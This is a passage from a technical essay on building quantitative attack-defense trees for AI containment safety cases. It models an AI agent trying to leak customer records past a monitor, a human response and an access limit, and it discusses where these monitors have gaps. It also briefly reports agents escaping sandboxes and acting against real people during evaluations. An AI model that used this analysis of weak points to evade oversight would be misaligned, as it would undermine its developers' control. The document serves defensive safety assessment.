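Every O in this list has a single member, so no defense has a backup. Suppose the developer adds a filter (f) that can block customer records from leaving by either route. It would go at the root, as a countermeasure to both routes, and the list would become ({a1}, {m, f}), ({a1}, {r, f}) and ({a2}, {l, f}). Each entry would then require two defenses to be absent. The list doesn't show how likely that is, or whether one fault could disable both.

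An empty O is worse, because it means the defender has no way to counter the actions in P. The stockroom tree gives ({steal key}, ∅), ({force lock}, {guard}) and ({force lock, bribe}, ∅), so the owner has no defense against two of the three. Kordy and Wideł's main example, about stealing money from a bank account, has eleven pairs, four of them with an empty O. In a containment argument, one such pair defeats the claim unless the developer can show that at least one of the actions in P is impossible for the model.

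Kordy and Wideł note that in the worst case the length of these lists grows exponentially with the size of the tree. An attack with 20 required steps and two ways to do each of them has more than a million pairs. For a large tree, a reviewer would need software to find the pairs that matter most, such as those with the fewest defenses in O.

### When two trees describe the same scenario

Another engineer might draw the example with three branches instead of two. In the first, the agent misuses its permitted access and no monitor flags it. In the second, it does the same and the response is late. In the third, it goes outside its permitted access and the limit fails. Its formula in the grammar is ORp(Cp(a1, m), Cp(a1, r), Cp(a2, l)). This tree has the same list of pairs as the original, so the two engineers agree about the scenario, and a reviewer shouldn't count their trees as two findings.

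Kordy and colleagues define a semantics as any rule that sorts trees into groups, where all the trees in a group describe the same scenario. They offer several because a difference that matters for one question may not matter for another. An example from Bossuat and Kordy brings this out. A student wants to get into a teacher's office. She can enter the building by breaking a window or picking a lock, and then has to pick the lock of the office:

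```
ANDp(ORp(break window, pick lock), pick lock)
```

Is this the same scenario as a tree with the single action "pick lock"?

Under the propositional semantics, the formula (window ∨ pick) ∧ pick is true exactly when "pick" is true, so the window makes no difference. This is the right answer if we want to know which skills the student needs, since a student who can pick locks needs no others.

The multiset semantics counts repeated actions. It gives two ways in, {window, pick} and {pick, pick}, and neither is the same as picking one lock. (O is empty throughout because nobody is defending the office.) Someone who wants to know what the student would have to do, or how long it would take, needs this version.

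The set semantics merges repeated actions but keeps alternatives that the propositional semantics discards. Here it gives two alternatives, {window, pick} and {pick}. The tree therefore also differs from "pick lock" under this semantics, but only because one alternative includes the window.

A De Morgan lattice semantics allows degrees between true and false. Kordy and colleagues use three values: fully effective (T), partially effective (M) and ineffective (F). OR takes the highest value among its children and AND takes the lowest. "Not" swaps T and F and leaves M unchanged. Suppose that in the running example the agent's actions, the monitor and the access limit are fully effective, but the response is only partially effective. Stopping the action then has the value M, the lower of T and M. Route 1 therefore also has the value M, route 2 has the value F, and the root has the value M.

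The result is hard to interpret here because the root event has a threshold. A partially effective response might hold the leak to 900 records or let 1,100 out, and only the larger leak counts as the root event. The value at the root also stays at M however many partially effective filters the developer adds there. Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer mention a version whose values run from 0 to 1. These look like probabilities but still combine by taking the highest or lowest, so two successive defenses worth 0.5 are no better than one. A lattice can help find routes that deserve attention, but it can't support a limit of 5%.

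| Semantics | What it turns a tree into | Is the office tree the same as "pick lock"? | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Morgan lattice | A degree of effectiveness for each choice of actions | Yes | Would the attack be fully, partly or not at all effective? |
| Propositional | A formula | Yes | Can the root event happen if these defenses work? |
| Set | A list of pairs, with repeats merged | No | Which actions, and which absent defenses, lead to the root event? |
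| Multiset | A list of pairs, with repeats counted | No | How many times must someone take each step? |

The table runs from the coarsest semantics to the finest. Kordy and colleagues proved that trees that match under the multiset semantics also match under the propositional semantics, and that trees that match under the propositional semantics also match under every De Morgan lattice. The set semantics falls between the multiset and propositional semantics, because merging the repeats in a multiset list gives the set list, and joining the pairs of the set list with "or" gives the formula. Two engineers whose trees match under the multiset semantics therefore don't need to compare them any further.

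Bossuat and Kordy call two nodes with the same label clones if they stand for the same act, and twins if they stand for separate acts of the same kind. In their example of a student stealing an exam, the questions and the solutions are on the same laptop. The two "access laptop" nodes are clones, because she only has to get into the laptop once. The two "save on USB" nodes are twins, because saving one file doesn't save the other. The propositional semantics treats all repeats as clones and the multiset semantics treats them all as twins, so neither suits a tree that contains both. Bossuat and Kordy therefore add an index to each label, the same for clones and different for twins. Kordy and Wideł have a simpler rule, under which a repeated label always means the same act and separate acts get different labels.

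This would come up in the running example if the monitor also watched route 2. The author might put m and r under a2 as well, as a backup for the access limit. But if both boxes have the label m, the tree implies that the monitor flags either both actions or neither, when it could flag only one. The author should label the boxes m1 and m2, and the responses r1 and r2. The possibility that one weakness makes the monitor miss both actions should then be dealt with separately.

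The set semantics with Kordy and Wideł's labeling rule seems the best default for a containment argument, because a reviewer who disagrees with the tree can say what is wrong with a particular pair. This is much harder to do with a formula.

### Matching calculations to the meaning

The choice of semantics also restricts what an analyst can calculate. An attribute is a quantity the analyst wants to know about the root, such as the attacker's lowest cost. Its attribute domain consists of the possible values and six operations, one each for OR, AND and C on both sides. For lowest cost, ORp takes the minimum and ANDp the sum, as in Schneier's tree. The opponent's actions have infinite cost because the proponent can't perform them.

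Kordy and colleagues give an example in which an attacker needs two actions, a and b, costing 5 and 7. The defender can counter with d, which the attacker can overcome with e at a cost of 6. The attacker's lowest cost is therefore 5 + 7 + 6 = 18. If somebody draws action a twice under the same AND, the new tree is equivalent to the original under the propositional semantics, because "a and a" is the same as "a". But the calculated cost rises to 5 + 5 + 7 + 6 = 23.

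An attribute domain is compatible with a semantics if trees that are equivalent under the semantics always get the same value. Lowest cost is compatible with the multiset semantics, where taking a step twice is a different scenario from taking it once and may well cost more. It is not compatible with the propositional semantics, which treats the two as equivalent even though adding a cost to itself changes the total. A domain compatible with one semantics is also compatible with every finer one.

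Infinitely many trees can have the same meaning, so an analyst can't check compatibility by comparing them all. Kordy and colleagues instead list changes that can be combined to redraw a tree in every way that preserves its meaning. The propositional semantics has 22 kinds of change, such as deleting a repeated item under an AND. If none of them can alter the value at the root, the domain is compatible.

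For a wide class of attributes, Kordy and Wideł found a simpler test of compatibility with the set semantics. The usual calculation from the leaves upward is compatible exactly when combining a value with itself under an AND leaves it unchanged. The minimum attacker skill passes this test because an attack requires only the skill of its hardest step, however often that step appears. The minimum cost fails because an AND adds the costs of its steps, so a repeated step is counted more than once.

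The underlying disagreement remains. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) describes several existing frameworks as mutually incompatible and shows how two of them give different costs for one small tree without defenses. An intruder must pass a turnstile and then a secured door. Distracting the guard at the turnstile costs $30, following an employee through the door costs $80, and a forged badge that works at either costs $100. Calculating upward from the leaves selects the cheapest option at each barrier and gives $30 + $80 = $110. The propositional interpretation gives $100, because the intruder can use the same badge twice.

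The correct figure depends on whether the badge can be reused. If the turnstile kept each badge, the intruder would need a second one for the door, and $110 would be correct. But if the badge can be reused, a defender who relies on $110 has overestimated the cost of the attack. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg propose a framework that covers both interpretations, in which the analyst specifies how shared steps behave instead of relying on the method's default assumption. A safety case should include this specification too, whichever method it uses.

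No label occurs twice in the running example. For such trees, Kordy and Wideł proved that calculating a value from the leaves gives the same result as calculating it directly from the list of pairs, for the class of attributes they consider. If the author used the label m on both routes, the guarantee would no longer cover every attribute in that class. Compatibility ensures only that matching trees get the same value, so if both omit the same route, both will get the same wrong value.

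### Common drawing errors

Bossuat and Kordy describe four frequent mistakes: refinements with a part missing, countermeasures in the wrong place, repeated labels whose subtrees differ, and one label for actions that are not really the same. The resulting drawings often look reasonable, but many of the mistakes are easier to see in the list of pairs. Here are some ways to get the example tree wrong:

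| Drawing | List of pairs |
|---|---|
| Correct tree | ({a1}, {m}), ({a1}, {r}), ({a2}, {l}) |
| Response left out | ({a1}, {m}), ({a2}, {l}) |
| Monitor and response joined by OR | ({a1}, {m, r}), ({a2}, {l}) |
| Access limit attached to the root | ({a1}, {m, l}), ({a1}, {r, l}), ({a2}, {l}) |
| a2 drawn a second time, without its limit | ({a1}, {m}), ({a1}, {r}), ({a2}, {l}), ({a2}, ∅) |

Leaving out the response makes the refinement incomplete. In Bossuat and Kordy's example, a student gets into a laptop with a username and a password, but the tree mistakenly omits the step of getting to the laptop. They suggest covering the labels of refined nodes and asking whether the children alone would achieve the goal. The list of pairs makes this check easier because it contains only basic actions.

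If the author forgets a required step in an attack, the attack looks easier than it is, and the developer errs on the side of caution. But forgetting a required part of a defense removes a whole pair from the tree. For example, the tree without a response in the table omits the possibility that a flag comes in time but nobody acts on it.

Joining the monitor and the response by OR means that either one is enough to stop the action, so the agent succeeds only if both are absent. This mistake is easy to make because people tend to think of each safeguard as a separate line of defense. Drawing m and r as separate countermeasures to a1 is the same mistake, since Kordy and colleagues treat separate countermeasures to one goal as alternatives. When two defenses appear together in O, a reviewer should ask whether each would stop the attack if the other were absent. The monitor would not, because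 a flag with no response doesn't stop the action.

Attaching the access limit to the root wrongly represents it as stopping both routes. The error is visible where l appears beside a1, because a1 is by definition an action that the limit permits. The error adds a second defense to both pairs on route 1, so the developer appears to have a backup that doesn't exist.

An attacker's countermeasure can also be in the wrong place. In one of Bossuat and Kordy's examples, a student can get a teacher's password by finding it on a sticky note or by trying every possibility. Security training counters the sticky note, and the tree shows social engineering (tricking the teacher into revealing the password) as a way around the training. This produces the pair ({sticky note, social engineering}, ∅). But a student who has tricked the teacher doesn't need the note, so social engineering belongs directly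 under the goal of getting the password, as a separate way to achieve it. To find mistakes like this, a reviewer can remove each action from P in turn and check whether the remaining ones would still achieve the goal.

The last tree in the table contains a2 twice, once with the access limit and once without. This can easily happen when somebody combines parts of a tree drawn by several people. The pairs ({a2}, {l}) and ({a2}, ∅) contradict each other about whether the limit matters. Either whoever drew the tree forgot to attach the limit the second time, or the two boxes describe different actions and one of them needs a new name. The formula would hide the problem, because (a2 ∧ ¬l) ∨ a2 simplifies to a2, which drops the access limit.

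Using one label for different actions is harder to detect, because the list may look normal. Bossuat and Kordy test for this by asking whether both nodes would get the same value for every attribute the analyst plans to calculate. Printing a five-page exam takes longer than printing one page of solutions, so the two "print" nodes need different names. In the running example, an author might use a2 both for opening a database and for changing a permission. The access limit might prevent one far more reliably than the other, and a reviewer who saw only ({a2}, {l}) would have no reason to suspect that a2 covered two actions.

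## Putting numbers on the tree

In the example tree, the agent gets the records out if the monitor misses its action, if the response comes too late, or if the access limit fails. The claim allows a 5% chance of this, so the developer has to put a number on each leaf and combine the numbers. The way to combine them depends on what they measure. For example, the developer can add up the costs of an attack's steps to get its total cost, but can't add up the steps' probabilities to get the probability of the attack.

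### From the leaves to the root

Bottom-up evaluation starts with a value for every basic action, then works up to the root, applying the attribute domain's operation for each kind of node. The table gives these operations for three attributes, where x and y are the values of a node's two children. For C, y is the value of the countermeasure.

| Node | Proponent's lowest cost | Lowest skill the proponent needs | Probability of success |
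|---|---|---|---|
| ORp | min(x, y) | min(x, y) | 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) |
| ANDp | x + y | max(x, y) | xy |
| Cp | x + y | max(x, y) | x(1 − y) |
| ORo | x + y | max(x, y) | 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) |
| ANDo | min(x, y) | min(x, y) | xy |
| Co | min(x, y) | min(x, y) | x(1 − y) |
| Opponent's basic action | ∞ | ∞ | its own probability |

For cost and skill, the value at a defender's node is what the attacker needs to defeat that defense. OR and AND therefore swap roles at the defender's nodes, as they did in the list of pairs. For probability, the value at each node is the chance that its own side succeeds, so OR and AND work the same way for both sides.

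Suppose that in the stockroom tree, stealing the key costs $200, forcing the lock $50 and bribing the guard $500. Getting past the guard costs min(∞, 500), or $500, so forcing the lock and getting past the guard costs $550. The root is min(200, 550), or $200, which makes stealing the key the cheapest attack. Suppose also that the three steps need skill levels of 3, 2 and 1, in the same order. Forcing the lock and bribing the guard needs level 2, the higher of the two levels. The root is min(3, 2), or 2, so this attack needs less skill than stealing the key, even though it costs more.

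In *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012) derive operations like these from the wording of the question. "What are the costs?" is too vague, because it doesn't specify whose costs, whether to take the lowest or the average, or whether the attacker can reuse tools.

Their example is an attack on a server. An insider needs a connection (€100) and a colleague's password (€200), a thief can steal the machine (€400), and a firewall counters attacks from outside. The cheapest attack is the insider's, at €300. The calculation excludes the outside attack because nothing in the tree counters the firewall. When they instead give every action, including the firewall, a success probability of 0.4, the outside attack succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the probability at the root is about 0.617.

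The same thing happens in the running example, where the agent's lowest cost is infinite because both routes have a countermeasure and the tree contains no way around either. This result only restates the assumption that the safeguards work. A safety case has to deal with a monitor that works 95% of the time, which requires probabilities.

The arithmetic is easy to automate. *ADTool* (Kordy, Kordy and colleagues, 2013) presents free software that evaluates trees of a few thousand nodes instantly. The software fills empty leaves with a worst-case value, such as infinite cost. But infinite cost is the worst case only for the party that bears it, so if the analyst is calculating the attacker's cost and forgets to fill in a leaf, every attack that needs that leaf looks unaffordable.

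### The running example

We assume that the monitor flags 95% of harmful actions (m = 0.95), that 90% of responses come in time (r = 0.90), and that the access limit holds 99% of the time (l = 0.99). These values are invented. We also assume that the agent is certain to try both routes (a1 = a2 = 1) and that the safeguards fail independently.

| Part of the tree | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
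| The developer stops the action on route 1 | 0.95 × 0.90 | 0.855 |
| Route 1 succeeds | 1 × (1 − 0.855) | 0.145 |
| Route 2 succeeds | 1 × (1 − 0.99) | 0.010 |
| At least one route succeeds | 1 − 0.855 × 0.99 | 0.154 |

The chance of the root event is about 15%, three times the limit. Each safeguard works at least 90% of the time, so the developer could truthfully call all three reliable in a written argument. But the developer needs all three to work, which happens only about 85% of the time.

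Kordy and colleagues warn that this calculation is valid only if the actions are independent. If one fault can disable both the monitor and the access limit, the figure of 0.154 is wrong.

### Any route or the best route

Some papers use "probability" for the probability of the single most likely attack, not the chance that at least one attack succeeds. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) calculates it by taking the maximum at an OR and the product at an AND. In its example, the attacker can take either one step that succeeds with probability 0.07 or two steps that succeed with probabilities 0.95 and 0.01. The second attack has a probability of 0.0095, so the result is 0.07. The chance that at least one of the two attacks succeeds is 0.079. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* also uses maximum and product,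 and its table of attributes calls the result simply "probability".

In the running example, the best single route has a probability of 0.145, which would be the right figure for an agent that tries only one route. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg note that the maximal probability of an attack depends on assumptions about how the attacker behaves. The claim in the running example covers anything the agent does in an attempt, including trying both routes, so the safety case should use 0.154.

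The gap is small here because route 2 rarely succeeds, but it can be much larger. If an agent had 20 independent routes that each succeeded 1% of the time, the best route would have a probability of 0.01, well within the limit, but the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Taking the maximum can also give the wrong probability within a route. Route 1 succeeds if the monitor misses the action (0.05) or the response is late (0.10). Software that takes the maximum at every OR would give the route a success probability of 0.10 instead of 0.145. A maximum makes sense where the agent chooses between options, but the agent doesn't choose which safeguard fails.

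*Attack tree metrics are operad algebras* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) gives the general formula for the probability that any attack succeeds. The formula takes each combination of basic steps that achieves the root, multiplies the probabilities that the steps in it happen and that the other steps don't, and adds up the products. In the running example, seven of the eight combinations of working and failed safeguards let the records out, so it is quicker to subtract the probability of the eighth, in which every safeguard works, from 1.

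This quantity doesn't fit the standard frameworks for attack trees, which require "A and (B or C)" to have the same value as "(A and B) or (A and C)". If A, B and C each have a probability of 0.5, the table's operations give 0.375 for the first and 0.4375 for the second, because the second counts A twice. Redrawing a tree this way before calculating may therefore change the answer.

### Which safeguard to improve

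The developer can now ask what would happen if one safeguard never failed:

| Change | Chance of the root event |
|---|---|
| None | 0.154 |
| Perfect monitor | 0.109 |
| Perfect response | 0.060 |
| Perfect access limit | 0.145 |

The developer has to improve at least two safeguards or add another one, because the chance would still be 6% even if every response came in time. Raising both m and r to 0.98 would bring the chance down to 4.9%.

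Improving the response lowers the root probability the most because the response has the most room for improvement. One extra percentage point of reliability has about the same effect for each safeguard, lowering the root probability by 0.89 points for the monitor, 0.94 for the response and 0.86 for the access limit. Which improvement to make first therefore depends on what each one costs, which the tree doesn't yet include.

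A mediocre backup could reduce the risk more than any of these changes. If the developer adds the filter that can block records from leaving by either route, and it works only 70% of the time, the chance of the root event falls to 0.154 × 0.30, or about 4.6%. This figure holds only if the filter fails independently of everything else, which a developer who wants to meet the limit has an obvious incentive to assume.

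### Where leaf values come from

According to *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues, 2018), basic actions have not proved easier to assess in practice, although that is the usual reason for splitting a goal into them. Most companies can find out how often criminals copy bank cards at cash machines, but they struggle to find figures for a particular copying technique. An analyst who keeps splitting may end up with leaves that nobody has data for.

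Tests are the best source for the monitor's miss rate. Suppose the developer stages 300 harmful actions and the monitor flags them all. If the miss rate were p and the trials were independent, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This drops below 5% once p is above about 1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no more than about 1%.

Drug researchers use the same reasoning when no patient in a study has a feared side effect. Their "rule of three" puts the upper limit on the side effect's rate at 3/n after n patients without it. The 95% confidence level is a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives a formula for other levels. At 99%, the limit for 300 clean trials is about 1.5%.

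The rule gives a high limit when there are few trials. After 30 clean trials the limit is about 10%, twice the miss rate assumed in the running example. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. For a safety case, overestimating the rate is safer than underestimating it, and more trials will correct the error.

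If each of the three safeguards passed 300 trials without a failure, the developer could support the 5% claim. To be 95% confident in all three limits at once, the developer needs about 98.3% confidence in each, which raises each limit to around 1.4%. The chance of the root event is then at most about 4% if the safeguards fail independently.

The developer could also test the whole system instead of using the tree. If 60 complete attempts all fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5%. Splitting the problem helps when the limit is much lower. Showing that RobotCorp meets its limit of 1 in 40,000 would take 120,000 complete attempts, all of which fail. But if harm required two safeguards to fail independently, each would need a failure rate of at most 0.5%, which takes only about 600 trials per safeguard with no failures. This reduction depends entirely on the assumption of independence,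 which testing the safeguards separately doesn't check.

All these limits apply only to cases like the ones tested. When a drug trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they studied for how long. The first question matters for monitors too, because something has to decide whether each test was a miss. If a scoring program records one miss in five as a catch, a true miss rate of 5% will look like 4%. For this reason, *Verifying agentic AI controls with attack tree micro simulations* (Schneider, 2026), a consultant's guide to testing the safeguards around AI agents, recommends that people check a sample of the scores.

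The second question is harder to answer for a model than for a drug. Testing three hundred slight variations on ten actions gives the developer little more information than ten trials would. A capable agent would also choose which action to take, and a drug's side effects involve no such choice. A monitor could miss 1% of the test cases overall and still miss one kind of action nearly every time. The value of m should therefore come from the hardest cases the red team can find, rather than from an average over easy and hard ones.

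Incident records are a weaker source. *How hard can it be?* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2024) takes its values from MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of techniques attackers have used in real campaigns. A technique's value is the number of times attackers used it for a given purpose, divided by the number of times they used any technique for that purpose. If one campaign used technique A to get in and another used both A and B, A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3.

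These figures describe what attackers do, but the database doesn't record how often a technique works. It also covers only attacks that somebody noticed and made public. Nicoletti and colleagues suggest that the frequencies may show which techniques are more likely, but not how much more likely.

Frequencies of this kind measure how popular a technique is, which doesn't matter in a containment argument because the claim assumes that the agent makes the attempt. A developer's own records would be more useful. Security logs record how long staff take to respond to alarms, and audits measure how often the permissions in force differ from the written ones. These records could support values for r and l, though response times for ordinary alarms may not predict how fast people would act on an alarm about their own AI agent.

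The remaining source is expert judgment, which will have to supply the values for many of the leaves for a misaligned model. It is more credible for a range or a ranking than for a single value. An engineer may have good reason to believe that the access limit is more reliable than the monitor but no reason to choose 0.99 over 0.98. Schneider suggests labeling each node with the kind of evidence behind it, from "assumed" and "design-reviewed" through laboratory and end-to-end tests to tests repeated across versions of the system. A reviewer could then see at once whether the value that decides the result is a guess.

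### Using ranges

Suppose the developer can justify only ranges of 0.90 to 0.97 for m, 0.80 to 0.95 for r, and 0.97 to 0.995 for l. The chance of the root event always falls when a safeguard gets more reliable, so it is highest when every value is at its lowest, at 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.97, or 30%. It is lowest when every value is at its highest, at 1 − 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.995, or 8%.

All of this range is above 5%, so the claim fails whichever values are right, even though the top of the range is more than three times the bottom. The developer can conclude that the safeguards need work without better measurements.

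Varying one leaf at a time, with the others at their original values, shows which measurement would narrow the range most:

| Leaf | Range | Chance of the root event |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor (m) | 0.90–0.97 | 14–20% |
| Response (r) | 0.80–0.95 | 11–25% |
| Access limit (l) | 0.97–0.995 | 15–17% |

The developer should measure response times first. The ranges also weaken the earlier finding that a perfect response helps more than a perfect monitor. This is true with the original values, but the order reverses if r is really 0.95 and m is 0.90. A perfect access limit helps least throughout the ranges.

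A range gives its extremes the same weight as its middle. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) instead assigns each possible value of a leaf a degree of confidence from 0 to 1. To combine two leaves, the method gives each pair of values the lower of their two degrees. Each possible result then gets the highest degree among the pairs that produce it.

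In their example, one number is either 3, with confidence 1, or 2, with confidence 0.4. The other is either 5, with confidence 1, or 6, with confidence 0.6. Both 3 + 5, with confidence 1, and 2 + 6, with confidence 0.4, give 8, so a sum of 8 has confidence 1. A sum of 7 has confidence 0.4, and a sum of 9 has confidence 0.6.

In the running example, if confidence in each leaf is 1 at its original value and falls linearly to 0 at both ends of its range, the root is 15.4% with confidence 1, between 12% and 23% with confidence of at least 0.5, and never outside 8% to 30%. A confidence of 0.5 records only how far the experts had to depart from their best guesses. It is not a 50% probability, and comparing it with the 5% limit would be a mistake.

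### When some values are missing

Bottom-up evaluation requires a value for every leaf. Buldas and colleagues avoid this requirement by treating the tree as a set of equations, which a solver can work through in any direction. The equations from the tree must hold, but the solver may relax conditions based on statistics and expert opinions, such as "this attack is at least as likely as that one", if they conflict.

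Suppose the developer in the running example finds in drills on route 1 that staff stop the action 86% of the time. If tests have shown that m is 0.95, r must be about 0.905. If m is unknown, the drills fit m = 0.95 and r = 0.905 just as well as m = 0.905 and r = 0.95. The developer should speed up the response in the first case and improve the monitor in the second.

This doesn't matter for the 5% claim, because the calculation uses only the product of m and r. Drills may be better evidence of that product than separate tests, since they include any tendency of the two to fail together. A reviewer can also use drills to find contradictions. If tests put m at 0.80, staff can't have stopped 86% of the same actions by responding to flags, so either the tests were harder than the drills or one of the figures is wrong.

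Buldas and colleagues tried their method on cash machine fraud, using figures they describe as illustrative. They had statistics for the root and four other nodes, and some expert rankings. The experts considered two kinds of theft equally likely, but their probabilities in the statistics were 0.0094 and 0.0150. To resolve the conflict, one of their two programs dropped the second statistic, and the other adjusted both figures, to 0.0113 and 0.0131.

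They report three complete sets of values, one based on the statistics alone and two that also use the rankings. All three have 0.0046 at the root but differ in the rest of the tree, so an analyst can infer very little about the leaves from the root value. The chance that a criminal with access to the machine completes the fraud is 0.67 in one, 0.49 in another and 0.25 in the third. The chance of stealing a card is 0.5 in the first and below 0.01 in the others.

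The value at the root also seems to be a mistake. Buldas and colleagues calculate it in their text from 83 attacks in six years on 300 machines, which gives 0.0461 per machine per year. Their table of inputs and all three solutions use 0.0046, a tenth of that. Both programs still found values to fit the lower figure, and they would have fitted the correct one just as easily by making access to the machine ten times as likely. Buldas and colleagues acknowledge that their method can check only whether data are consistent, not whether they are accurate.

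### False precision

A critic might therefore object that the numbers make guesswork look like measurement. The running example's result is 0.15355, but at least the last three digits mean nothing when one input could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.95. People also tend to repeat the result without the assumptions. Schneider warns that reporting a safeguard's failure rate without a confidence interval gives stakeholders "a false sense of precision". Even Nicoletti and colleagues, who defend using probabilities, concede that incomplete information is a reason not to take raw numbers at face value.

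They argue that probabilities can still help people compare options while designing a system, as long as a strict framework governs their use. Buldas and colleagues go further and claim that "any consistent valuation is better than no valuation", because it lets the analyst explore what would happen if a value changed.

That is reasonable for someone exploring a design, but it is too low a standard for a safety case. A developer could easily find consistent values that put the root at 4%, and those values would not be evidence that the safeguards work.

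Leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the guesses. A developer who writes that the monitor is "highly reliable" and the response "prompt" has also made assumptions about m and r, but a reviewer can't check whether those assumptions yield 5%. With numbers, a reviewer who thinks r is 0.80 instead of 0.90 can work out that the chance of the root event is 25% instead of 15%, and the reviewer and the developer can then argue about response times.

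This reply works better for showing that a claim fails than for showing that it holds. Rough values were enough to show that the claim fails in the running example, because even the most favorable ones gave 8%. To show that a claim holds, the developer needs even the least favorable values to give a result within the limit. If the three safeguards were equally reliable, the bottom of each range would have to be at least 0.983, and a value that high needs test results to support it. The ranges would also have to allow for safeguards that fail together, and no range for m, r and l can allow for a third route missing from the tree.

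## Representing monitoring, response and repeated attempts

So far, m and r have been fixed numbers describing a single attempt. In practice, monitoring is a series of events. A monitor observes the agent and raises a flag, someone decides how to respond, and the response takes effect before or after the records have gone. The same agent may also try again later.

### From a monitoring arrangement to nodes

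Whoever draws the tree can start by answering five questions about the arrangement:

| Question | Where the answer goes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What does the monitor observe? | m, because it can't flag what it can't see | A list of the places where monitors run |
| What does it flag? | m | Staged harmful actions |
| Who decides what to do about a flag? | r | Drills and records of past decisions |
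| What can the response stop? | r | Tests of the mechanism that stops the agent |
| How fast is all this? | r, together with the speed of the attack | Timed drills |

A test can feed staged actions straight to the monitor, which makes it easy to overlook whether the monitor would observe those actions in deployment. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's report on the breach, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the company's present monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day earlier if it had been running. In a tree, a monitor that isn't running counts as a failure of m, however well it does in tests. If the monitor in the running example flags 95% of the harmful actions it reads but reads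 only 80% of them, m is 0.76 and the chance of the root event is 32%.

OpenAI's statement covers what the monitor would have flagged and how much time the staff would have had. It doesn't address whether they would have stopped the agents in that time, which is what r measures. Evaluators could also confirm a good deal about m without learning anything about r. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes separate claims for independent evaluators inside AI companies to assess: that monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect a rogue one, and that they are trusted. The paper deliberately leaves out sandboxes and blocking.

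Many monitoring arrangements have several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes that read the model's internal activity, then an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. How a tree should combine such layers depends on what each one receives. If each layer receives only what the previous one passed on, all of them have to work, so they belong under an AND. With four layers that each pass on 95% of harmful actions, only 81% would reach a person. If every layer checks everything and can raise the alarm alone, they belong under an OR, and at the same 95% rate all four would miss only about 6 harmful actions in a million. That figure assumes that the layers share no blind spots, which is unlikely if the monitors are built from similar models.

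Each value along such a chain also has to be conditional on the steps before it. In the running example, r is the share of flagged harmful actions that staff stop in time, so m × r is the chance of stopping the action even if m and r are not independent. The developer has to measure r on the kind of flags a real attempt would produce. If the drills use obvious alarms and the real ones would be ambiguous, the measured r is too high.

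### Detection and prevention

A monitor can't be a countermeasure by itself, because a flag doesn't stop anything. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as preventing harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review. If the author attaches only m to a1, the calculated chance of the root event is 6%, the same as if the response were perfect. Engineers who drew a tree for cash machines also had trouble placing measures that only detect.

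The running example avoids this by putting m and r under an AND. Attack-countermeasure trees, which have separate node types for detection and mitigation, give the same probability for route 1. Separate types let software look for a detection with no mitigation attached, whereas the grammar of attack-defense trees allows Cp(a1, m) because m is a valid goal for the developer.

With typed nodes, an analyst would also naturally ask which detections share a response. Suppose the developer adds another monitor on route 1, also with a value of 0.95, and that the two monitors miss actions independently. If both alert the same team, the defense is "either monitor flags the action, and the team responds in time", and the chance of the root event is 11%. If each monitor has its own team, and the teams also fail independently, the chance is 3%, which meets the 5% limit.

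An author who prefers attack-defense trees can get much of this benefit by starting labels with "detect" or "respond" and checking that every "detect" node is joined to a "respond" node by AND. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how well a developer can both oversee its agents' actions and intervene in them. To use such measurements in a tree, the developer would need separate figures for oversight and intervention.

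*Hackers vs. Security* (Arias, Budde and colleagues, 2019) makes a related distinction between passive defenses, such as encryption, and reactive defenses, such as the police, which start only after somebody has detected the attack. It adds a node for an attack that must overcome a reactive defense. In the running example, the access limit is passive, while the monitor and response are reactive. AISI adopted both types of measure after agents in one of its own cyber evaluations acted against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter internet access controls and real-time monitoring as separate changes.

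Some monitoring detects an attempt too late to stop it. If an auditor reads the agent's logs every Friday, the audit adds nothing to r for a ten-minute transfer on a Tuesday. The author should leave the audit out of the tree for a single attempt, even though it could prevent the next attempt.

### How a better monitor can raise the risk

The earlier calculations changed one leaf at a time and held the others fixed. Monitoring often makes this assumption false because the monitor's output determines how much work the reviewers have.

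Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, nearly all harmless, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of them, giving reviewers about 50 false alarms a day. The developer makes the monitor more sensitive, which raises m from 0.95 to 0.99 but also raises the false alarm rate to 3%, or about 300 a day. The reviewers fall behind, and r drops from 0.90 to 0.70. These numbers, like the original values, are invented.

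| Setting | m | r | Chance of the root event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.154 |
| More sensitive, and reviewers keep up | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.118 |
| More sensitive, and reviewers fall behind | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.314 |
| Less sensitive, and reviewers respond faster | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.136 |

The more sensitive monitor doubles the risk. Even if the reviewers kept up, it would lower the risk by less than 4 percentage points, and that reduction disappears once r falls below about 0.864. A less sensitive monitor would improve on the original if it raised r to 0.97.

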